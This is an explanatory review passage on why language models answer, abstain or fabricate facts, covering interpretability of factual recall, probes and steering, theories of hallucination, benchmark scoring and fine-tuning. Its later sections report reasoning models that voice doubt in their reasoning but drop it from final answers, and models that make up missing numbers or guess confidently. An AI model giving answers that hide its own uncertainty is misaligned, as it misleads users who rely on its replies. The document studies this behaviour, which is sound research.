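# How language models decide whether to answer, and where fabricated answers come from

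## What happens when a model answers, abstains or fabricates, and how can researchers look inside?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When asked a factual question, it may answer correctly, reply that it lacks the information, or make something up. Made-up answers read as fluently as correct ones. Researchers usually call them hallucinations, though they disagree about the word. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside such networks as well as their output. Since 2023, researchers have used it to produce a fairly detailed account of how models retrieve facts and, more recently, some evidence about what happens when a model has no fact to retrieve.

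Two questions used as running examples come from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic of its own model Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays and told to answer in one word, the model replied "Basketball". When asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name it had no information on, it apologised and wrote that it could not find "a definitive record" of such a sports figure. The researchers also gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the formatting that marks a conversation between a human and an assistant, and it continued with pickleball and described the game.

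The three possible outcomes are a correct answer, an abstention (the model declines because it lacks the knowledge) and a fabrication (the model supplies specific content without the information to support it). By this definition, a lucky guess is still a fabrication, and mistaking lucky guesses for knowledge can distort experiments. If a model guesses at random among three sports for a thousand athletes it has no information about, it will be right about 333 times, and a researcher who checks only the answers will credit it with knowing 333 facts. A wrong answer is not necessarily a fabrication, since a model can faithfully reproduce an error or an outdated claim from its training data.

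Abstention also differs from safety refusal, where a model declines because it was trained to treat the request as harmful. Claude 3.5 Haiku knows plenty about cleaning with bleach and ammonia. It will write an advertisement for cleaning with either one, but it declines to write one for cleaning with both together because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "knowledge refusal" for cases where the model declines by citing a lack of information or database access. The wording of a reply doesn't reliably show which kind of refusal occurred. Claude's safety refusals typically open with "I apologize", and so did its reply about Batkin.

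### From tokens to a reply

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 for the older models discussed below), one token is picked, and the model runs again with that token added to the text. "Basketball" was a likely next token after the Jordan question, while "I", the start of "I apologize", was the likely one after the Batkin question. The model therefore makes much of the choice between answering and abstaining at the first token of its reply, where Lindsey and colleagues focus their analysis.

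Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever it receives. They then train it further to hold a dialogue, follow requests and sometimes decline them, which makes it an assistant model. Anthropic describes Haiku as operating like a base model in the pickleball completion, but the network had already been through the later training. The example therefore shows how an assistant model behaves outside a dialogue, and is weaker evidence about what a base model would do.

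Inside, the network is a stack of layers. Every token position has its own vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update for token *i* at layer *ℓ* as a plain sum:

*x*(*i*, *ℓ*) = *x*(*i*, *ℓ* − 1) + *a*(*i*, *ℓ*) + *m*(*i*, *ℓ*)

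The term *a* comes from the attention sublayer, which has several attention heads working in parallel. Each head copies information from earlier token positions to later ones. The term *m* comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayer, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

Because every component only adds to the residual stream, a researcher can subtract one contribution or insert another and see what changes. Attention at each token can use only that token and earlier ones, so the whole name "Michael Jordan" first becomes available at the token "Jordan".

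### How a model recalls a fact

The best-understood part of this machinery is how a model gets from "Michael Jordan" and "sport" to "basketball", which two studies described in 2023. Geva and colleagues tested two older models, GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters), on about 1,200 factual queries each. In a series of posts titled *Fact Finding*, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied only one model, Pythia 2.8B, and one kind of fact, which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays. Together, their results describe a sequence of three steps.

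The model first gathers the parts of the name in one position, since neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies the basketball player. In Pythia, attention heads in the first two layers copy the earlier part of the name to the position of its last token. At this stage, a simple classifier cannot identify the athlete's sport very well from that position, which holds something closer to the name tokens side by side. When the Google DeepMind team replaced the output of all later attention sublayers with averages, accuracy fell only slightly, which suggests that the gathering is finished after those two layers.

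In the next stage, enrichment, the MLP sublayers of the following five layers convert the assembled name into a representation of the person, from which the sport can be read with about 90% accuracy. Pythia looks up the sport even without being asked about it. When the team gave it only an athlete's name, they could still read out the sport with slightly lower accuracy.

Geva and colleagues measured enrichment across many kinds of subject. They converted the vector at the last token of the subject's name into a ranking of vocabulary tokens, took the top 50, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", the list included Marvel, Ultron and Stark. The share of related tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP sublayers in GPT-2 reduced this share by about 88%, while zeroing attention sublayers reduced it by less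 than 30%.

The last step is extraction, in which attention moves the requested attribute to the final position, where the answer will appear. Geva and colleagues blocked attention from that position to chosen parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the words expressing the relation ("plays the sport of") lowered the probability of the correct answer by 35–45%, and blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%. The relation mattered at earlier layers than the subject did, so information about the relation reaches the final position first. In 68% of the GPT-2 queries, at least one attention sublayer wrote an update to the final position whose top-ranked token was the eventual answer. That answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the attention heads are evidently selecting one attribute out of many.

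In Pythia, most of the selection happened in one attention head in layer 16. The team built a three-way classifier directly from that head's weights, replaced everything the model computes from the name's last token in layer 16 and later with it, and kept 98% accuracy.

Later work has supported the outline of this account better than its details. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar circuit in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, an open model family from Google. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found several independent mechanisms whose outputs add up on the correct attribute, which suggests that a single pathway is an idealisation. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* is one of several later works that treat the 2023 account as standard and refine it. Its survey of earlier work notes that a simple linear transformation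 approximates the whole process for some relations.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) present a more serious challenge in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, which compares model families. GPT and Llama models relied on early MLP sublayers, as expected, but in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention sublayers contributed more. The evidence is somewhat mixed. One test pointed to attention, while a second found little effect from it. The researchers concluded that the second test had not suppressed attention properly, and a stricter test then agreed with the first. The featured models are also small, at 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the tests used a sample of 100 facts. The result is still evidence against assuming that the pattern found in GPT models holds for all other model families.

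Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 facts each. They confirmed that enrichment ends early, on average around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. Each fact depended on several layers rather than one, and these had to process the name in turn, often with gaps between them. For over 80% of facts, a second, deeper set of layers could do the same job. The researchers found this second set only by interfering with the first, so it is unknown whether a model ever uses it in ordinary operation.

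All of these recall experiments kept only questions that the model answered correctly, so the three-step account describes successful recall. Ferrando and colleagues also criticize the earlier literature for this restriction. With "Michael Batkin", the model can gather the name as usual, but there is presumably little information to load. Even then, nothing in the three steps would obviously prevent the last one from producing some sport.

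### Reading a model's internal state

The simplest tool for looking inside a model is a probe, which is a small classifier. A researcher runs the model on many examples, records the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, and labels each example (say, "fabricated" or "sound"). The researcher then trains the probe to predict the label from the recorded vector. The probe is often just a weighted sum of the vector's entries, so training it amounts to finding a direction in the model's activity that separates the two groups.

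Researchers commonly grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe rates six answers for how likely each is to be a fabrication. The three fabricated answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three sound ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The fabricated answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a fabricated and a sound answer, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

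A probe's AUROC is different from the share of answers it labels correctly. This probe has an AUROC of 0.89, but with a cut-off at 0.5 it labels four out of six answers correctly. AUROC also does not depend on how common fabrications are. If 50 answers in 1,000 are fabrications, and a probe flags 40 of them along with a tenth of the 950 sound answers, then 95 of its 135 flags are wrong.

Even an excellent probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. For example, Pythia looks up an athlete's sport early, even when the prompt is just the athlete's name. A probe will find the sport in the residual stream, but the prompt doesn't ask about it and the model may never mention it. A probe can also succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with the property of interest, such as how rare a name is.

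To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. The Google DeepMind team describe training a probe to read the sport, then overwriting only the part of the activity that the probe reads. If the model now names a different sport, later layers must have been using that part.

### Intervening

Overwriting activity with values recorded from another prompt is called activation patching. A second kind of intervention is steering, which adds a chosen direction *d* to the residual stream with some strength *α*:

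*x*(new) = *x* + *α* · *d*

If steering along a direction makes the model abstain, that direction can cause abstention, but it may still play little part in ordinary abstentions. The usual worry is that the steering is too strong. Ferrando and colleagues used values of *α* around twice the length of the residual stream vector. An addition that large could disrupt a model in many ways, so they compared their results with those of ten random directions applied at the same layer and strength.

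In ablation, the researcher instead removes a component's output, replaces it with an average, or strips a direction out of the model's weights so that no layer can write to it. If a behaviour then disappears, it depended on what was removed, at least under those conditions. A null result is harder to interpret, because a model can lose the part it normally uses and still give the right answer through the backup routes that Hochman and colleagues found.

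### Features and attribution graphs

Probes and steering both need a direction to start from, and a probe finds one only for a property that somebody thought to label. Individual neurons are not much help, because most of them respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder gets around this by learning a large dictionary of directions, called features, and describing each residual stream vector as a sum of a few of them:

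*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Here the *d*'s are the features, the *a*'s measure how active each one is, and *b* is a constant. Training rewards reconstructing *x* accurately and keeping nearly all of the *a*'s at zero. Many of the resulting features respond to a recognisable concept. Researchers name them by looking at the texts that activate them, so a label like "unknown name" is an interpretation and may be rough. Like a successful probe, an active feature is evidence that the model represents something, but it doesn't show that the model uses it.

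A sparse autoencoder breaks down the model's state at one point, while a transcoder imitates a computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed transcoders to help trace circuits. A transcoder receives the same input as an MLP sublayer and learns to predict that sublayer's output through sparse features, so researchers can follow how one feature feeds another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extended the idea so that a feature can write to its own layer and all later ones. They trained such transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest of which had 30 million features, and replaced the MLP sublayers with them.

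Researchers use this "replacement model" to draw an attribution graph for one prompt at a time. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the candidate outputs. An arrow's weight is the activity of the source feature multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so researchers prune about nine in ten nodes, keeping roughly 80% of the explained behaviour, and then group related features by hand.

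Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which together with "capital" features promoted "Austin". There was also a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph described the replacement model, they tested the hypothesis on Haiku itself by suppressing the Texas features and switching on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Haiku uses the intermediate step. The same team's account of the Jordan and Batkin replies also relies on a graph combined with interventions.

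The graphs leave out a lot. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacement models for an 18-layer test model, excluding easy cases, and the best one picked the same next token as the original in only half of the cases. They add correction terms for each prompt to close the gap, but nobody can interpret those terms. The method also takes attention patterns as given, so a graph can show what a head carried from the name to the answer position, but not why the head attended to the name.

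In a joint overview by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that replications on small open models reproduced many of the original findings, again with missing pieces. They compare a graph to a record of one run of a program, because a graph can show how a model added 57 and 39 but not how it adds in general. The Anthropic team estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases, including Jordan and Batkin, come from that quarter.

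## Why does training leave models inclined to guess?

Text containing "plays the sport of" nearly always continues with a sport. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting such continuations and doesn't label them true or false, so naming some sport is a good prediction even for a model with no information about Michael Batkin. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical version of this argument and adds a second argument, about grading, to explain why later training doesn't remove the guessing. The four researchers, three of whom work or worked at OpenAI, published a revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

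"Why Language Models Hallucinate" defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. Unlike "fabrication", the term includes errors the model has copied and excludes guesses that happen to be right. In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

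### Generating text and judging text

Kalai and colleagues start from an idealised case in which the training text contains no errors. They divide all plausible statements into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. They want to know how often a base model will generate a statement from *E*, and they call this rate err.

To find out, they compare generation with a classification task. Half of the statements in the task come from the training distribution and half are random picks from *E*, and the model has to sort the valid ones from the errors. Any language model can do this without extra training, because it already assigns a probability to every statement. The researchers count a statement as accepted if its probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and as rejected otherwise. If err(class) is the share of statements that this procedure misclassifies,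 then

err ≥ 2 · err(class) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The proof treats wrongly accepted errors and wrongly rejected valid statements separately. Each error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the task. The model accepts an error only if its probability of generating that error is above 1/|*E*|, which is twice the error's share of the task. Each wrongly accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to the misclassification rate.

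Now suppose that wrongly rejected valid statements make up 5% of the task. Only half of the task comes from the training distribution, so these statements make up 10% of that distribution. The model gives them all a low probability. If it generates low-probability statements as often as they occur in the training distribution, it will do so 10% of the time. Few of these can be valid, because there are only |*V*| valid statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest must be errors, which gives the factor of two again.

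The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the correct date and "I don't know". *δ* measures miscalibration, the gap between how often the model generates statements to which it assigns a probability above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training distribution. Pre-training should keep this gap small, since otherwise scaling all of those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions.

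A calibrated model will generate errors wherever it would have trouble recognising them. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can tell "Greetings" from "Greatings" and avoid the misspelling. No pattern connects people with their birthdays, so wrong birthdays are harder to recognise. A model could avoid errors by always replying "I don't know" or by only reciting its training documents, but it would then be a poor model of the text it is pre-trained to match.

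### Birthdays that appear only once

The researchers derive a more specific bound for facts that follow no pattern. They assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the other answers, and that there is only one way to write it. They also assume that questions come up as often in use as they do in training. The training data may contain "I don't know" as a reply to some questions.

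The bound depends on the singleton rate, sr. This is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the total number of training examples, *N*. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*(*c*)| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *E*(*c*) is the set of wrong answers to question *c*, and the minimum is over all questions.

Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else, giving a singleton rate of 20%. With 364 wrong dates per person, the first correction is about 0.5 percentage points. The second is about 1.5 points, so a perfectly calibrated base model would give a wrong date for at least 18% of birthday questions. Kalai and colleagues round this to "at least 20%", a fair approximation for very large datasets. With one million statements and the same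 singleton rate, the second correction grows to almost 12 points and the minimum error rate falls to about 8%. With 10,000 statements, the second correction exceeds the singleton rate, so the bound no longer guarantees any errors.

The bound holds even for a model that has memorised all 20 million of those birthdays, so it does not depend on models forgetting what they have seen only once. The share of singletons is used to estimate how much is missing from the data altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the statements so far concern people who appear only once, then roughly a fifth of further statements will concern people who have not appeared at all. The model has no information about these people's birthdays, but a calibrated model will still supply a date about as often as ordinary text does, and a random date is right one time in 365.

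A calibrated model can also get close to the floor in this setting. Kalai and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can achieve an error rate at most slightly above the singleton rate. They also cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

### How much the theory explains

Country capitals fit the theory well. They appear many times in training data, so their singleton rate is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles fit less well. Publication lists, web pages and journals tend to mention the same work repeatedly, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues attribute this instead to neural networks storing titles less reliably than a database would. They explain some counting errors in a similar way. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered either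 two or three when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because it receives tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled out the word and counted correctly. These explanations are reasonable, but they mean that the singleton rate only gives a lower bound on one source of error and can't predict the total.

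The framework also began with a narrow definition of truth. Kalai and Vempala introduced it in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), where a fact is any statement that can occur in the training distribution. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. That version also had no prompts, so it couldn't represent a question and its answer. The newer version adds prompts and abstentions and allows any set of statements to count as errors, but it still assumes that the training text contains no errors.

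The most important condition is calibration, because it limits the result to base models. Training a model as an assistant can stop its probabilities from matching the statistics of text. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues argue that a well-behaved assistant model should be poorly calibrated in their sense, since it should abstain where ordinary text would supply a date. OpenAI's blog post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), lists the inevitability of hallucinations among common misconceptions. The theorem therefore explains why a base model would complete the Batkin sentence with a sport, but not why assistant models still guess.

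### Grading that rewards guesses

The second argument concerns the tests that developers use to compare models. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead loses three points, the 60% guess averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so abstaining scores higher.

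In general, with a penalty *L* for wrong answers, guessing pays only if the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score of a guess at 60% | Score for abstaining | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0 | 75% |
| 9 | −3.0 | 0 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The exception is WildBench, in which a model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest three or four points for a reply that doesn't help the user, and five or six for a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

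Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 63.2%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, but with a one-point penalty for errors, it would score about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5. OpenAI's earlier figures for the same pair differed somewhat, with GPT-5-mini abstaining on 52% of questions, but showed the same pattern.

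The researchers then told both models to give their best guess because only correct answers would count. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, while its errors rose to 76.7%. It answered about 62 more of every 100 questions but got only about six more right. Evidently, it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have gotten wrong.

A February 2026 experiment tested a simple remedy on four larger models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the procedure returned "I don't know". Errors fell for all four models, but so did accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy, even though it improved every model's score when each wrong answer lost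 a point.

The researchers propose writing the scoring rule into each question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. This helped at every penalty, but at a penalty of zero they had to use a different version, which picks the better of the two answers and never abstains. They acknowledge that ordinary users rarely state a penalty, and that their scheme does not handle hedged replies such as "I would guess" well.

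All of this is good evidence that common benchmarks favour models that guess, but weaker evidence that benchmarks are the reason models guess. Kalai and colleagues make the plausible claim that developers optimise benchmark scores throughout development, but they didn't train models under different scoring rules and compare the results.

### What fine-tuning teaches

Some experiments vary the training itself, mostly in fine-tuning, where developers continue training a base model on a smaller set of examples. Later sections cover related interpretability research, including a claim that neurons linked to hallucination already arise in pre-training and evidence that assistant training reuses a mechanism from the base model.

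Researchers have long conjectured that fine-tuning a model on answers it doesn't know teaches it to state things without support. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using the base version of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and simple questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To check which answers the model already knew, they collected 170 replies to each question, using ten prompts and taking the most likely answer plus 16 random samples from each. They classified a fact as unknown if none of the replies was correct, which was the case for 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the resulting models on other questions.

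The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its test performance usually peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had learned all of them, and its accuracy on the test questions had fallen, by more when the share of unknown facts was larger. A simple formula fitted the results well:

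accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Here *k* and *u* are the shares of the whole fine-tuning set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned so far. Learning an unknown fact harmed the model about as much as learning a known fact helped it.

The damage extended to facts the model had known very well. A model fine-tuned only on unknown facts correctly answered 95.6% of the questions in the best-known category at its performance peak, but only 55.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on types of question absent from the fine-tuning set, so training on the locations of obscure places could lead to errors about who founded a company.

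Gekhman and colleagues think the model learned a general behaviour of giving ungrounded answers, which fits the spread to unrelated questions. But the model had to answer every question in these runs, so it is hard to tell a new habit of guessing from the loss of old facts. A later paper, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), formulates a "forgetting law", which suggests that lost facts are at least part of the explanation. The original experiment also tested only one model, and only on short answers.

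In the same study, Gekhman and colleagues also tested a fine-tuning set in which half of the facts were unknown, replacing the answers to those facts with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions, and 61.8% of its answers were correct. With the original labels, the model answered every question and was right 43.0% of the time. Longer training reduced that accuracy to 38.8%, but didn't change the accuracy of the model trained on the new labels on the questions it answered.

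Per 100 questions, relabelling cut wrong answers from 57 to about 22 and correct answers from 43 to about 36. For most purposes this seems like a good trade, but the relabelled model would rank lower on a benchmark that counts only correct answers. This is an example of the conflict Kalai and colleagues describe, in a model whose training the researchers controlled.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), by Kang and colleagues, offers a possible reason why relabelling works. As Gekhman and colleagues summarise the finding, a fine-tuned model given a question outside its knowledge imitates the replies that accompanied unknown examples during fine-tuning. It will produce specific dates and places if those replies did, and abstain if they were "I don't know". The labels chosen for a fairly small set of obscure questions could then affect how a model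 handles every question outside its knowledge.

*R-Tuning* (2023) had already used fine-tuning to teach abstention, on three LLaMA-type models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Its main version keeps the correct answer in the training examples and adds an expression of certainty or uncertainty, so the model learns to signal doubt while still answering. A variant called R-Tuning-R teaches outright refusals such as "I do not know the answer". On sets of unanswerable questions, this variant refused very often, while the original and conventionally fine-tuned models seldom did. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often a model will wrongly decline questions it could have answered.

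### What reasoning training does to abstention

Besides fine-tuning current models on examples, developers use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, often by rewarding the model when an automatic check finds its final answer correct. If Kalai and colleagues are right about incentives, this stage should make models more willing to guess, because it trains them directly on something like right-or-wrong grading.

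*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of this so far. It tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some of the questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others omit necessary information. For example, one gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks for the dose without stating the dog's weight. The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, and pointing out what is missing counts as abstaining. A small Llama model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models don't mean much.

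The effect of reinforcement learning is clearest in Tülu 3, a set of openly released models that includes a version from each stage of assistant training. Abstention improved in most scenarios as the Llama 3.1 base model was fine-tuned on example replies and then trained on human preferences, but it fell after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. On questions with missing context, however, abstention had already dropped sharply during fine-tuning, perhaps because the fine-tuning data contained few of them.

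Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary assistant models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had improved their accuracy. When the researchers deleted the background information from a maths problem, the models often made up the missing numbers and solved it anyway. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

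Reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning text but left it out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a similar mismatch between reasoning models' internal states and their replies. A system prompt that listed situations in which the model should not answer helped both ordinary and reasoning models abstain when they should, without many more unnecessary abstentions. Among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, larger models did no better.

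These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and evidence on newer ones is mixed. GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model, and it abstained on more than half of the SimpleQA questions, so reasoning training doesn't necessarily make models less willing to abstain. But the blog Live in the Future reports the evaluation company Artificial Analysis's results for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The model had the highest accuracy yet on a test of factual knowledge, at 57%, but when it didn't know the answer, it reportedly gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten. This figure is second-hand and deserves some caution.

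The four larger models in the *Nature* study were also overconfident, even when the question included the penalty for an error. When Kalai and colleagues raised the penalty, the models abstained more often, with one exception. But at penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

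## How does a model tell a name it knows from one it does not?

A model can treat Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin differently only if its internal activity distinguishes the familiar name from the unfamiliar one. Ferrando and colleagues looked for this difference in Gemma 2 and found some features that are active mostly on names the model can recall facts about, and others that are active mostly on names it can't. Later tests give stronger evidence that these features detect familiarity than that the model relies on them when it decides whether to answer.

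### Finding the features

The researchers took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, an open database of facts. Each entity has several attributes, such as a player's birthplace, birth date and teams. They gave the base model sentences to complete, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and compared the completions with Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

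Requiring two correct attributes gives some protection against lucky guesses, though a model could still guess both the genre and the year of a song. The test may also miss a player the model knows well, if it doesn't know the attributes tested. The researchers acknowledge both problems and say they wanted a reasonable separation rather than a perfect one.

They then recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name and broke it down into features, using a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2. To find features that respond to unfamiliar names, they calculated a separation score for each one:

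*s*(unknown) = *f*(unknown) − *f*(known)

Here *f*(unknown) is the share of unknown entities on which the feature is active, and *f*(known) is the same share for known entities. A feature active on 90 of 100 unknown players and 10 of 100 known players scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A feature active on every name scores 0. For features that respond to familiar names, the score is *f*(known) − *f*(unknown).

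The researchers wanted features that work for any type of entity, so they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types. The made-up scores below show the effect of this choice.

| Feature | Players | Films | Songs | Cities | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Feature A has the higher average, but feature B ranks first because A hardly separates known from unknown cities. The researchers also excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens, since those respond to much more than names.

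In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The most general features were also in the middle layers, as in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. This fits the earlier account of recall, since the model has probably loaded most of what it can about a name by the middle of the network.

The top unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on the made-up names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" (presented as a film) and "Turquoise Submarine" (presented as a Beatles song). The top known-entity feature is active on the real versions of all three. Both features also respond to types of entity that weren't used to select them, including companies, landmarks and places from fantasy worlds.

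### How well the features detect knowledge

As a further check, the researchers used 283 songs released after August 2024, the models' training cutoff. A model should recognise none of them.

| Model | Unknown-entity feature active | Known-entity feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |

The differences are in the right direction, but in both Gemma models the unknown-entity feature did not activate on nearly half of the songs. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data, for example because an older song has the same name. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested the two Gemma 2 2B features on 800 entities that were not used to select them. The known-entity feature had an AUROC of 0.87 and the unknown-entity feature 0.75, so both are informative but neither is close to perfect.

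Ferrando and colleagues conclude that the predictability of the text alone can't explain these features. It was a plausible explanation because "Men" is easy to predict after "12 Angry", while the last part of an obscure name is not. But when they tested Gemma 2 2B on ordinary web text, the correlation between a token's predictability and the feature's activity was 0.07 for the known-entity feature and zero for the unknown-entity feature.

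The first of these correlations is weaker evidence than it looks, because the known-entity feature is active on only 0.6% of tokens. A feature that is nearly always off can't correlate strongly with anything that varies across all tokens. If the feature simply switched on and off, and predictability differed by a full standard deviation between the tokens where it was on and those where it was off, the correlation would still be only about 0.08. The evidence against the alternative is therefore stronger for the unknown-entity feature.

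Sorting entities into known and unknown also does not show whether recognition comes in degrees. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, trained probes on twelve assistant models, using 1,200 real Polish people and cities of varying popularity and 240 invented ones. In Bielik 11B, a model developed for Polish, the probe's familiarity score tended to rise with the number of Wikipedia page views (a rank correlation of 0.57). In Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3 14B, the probe separated real names from invented ones but hardly distinguished famous real names from obscure ones (correlations of about 0.1).

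The probes separated real from invented names with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.93 in the largest model of each family. A classifier given only the spelling of the names reached 0.79, so some of the probes' success may come from invented names looking slightly odd.

### Steering the assistant model

To test whether recognizing a name affects whether a model declines to answer, Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown entities to the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B. The model declined some of them without intervention. The researchers then strengthened one feature at a time, at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message, and counted stock phrases such as "I don't have access to real-time information".

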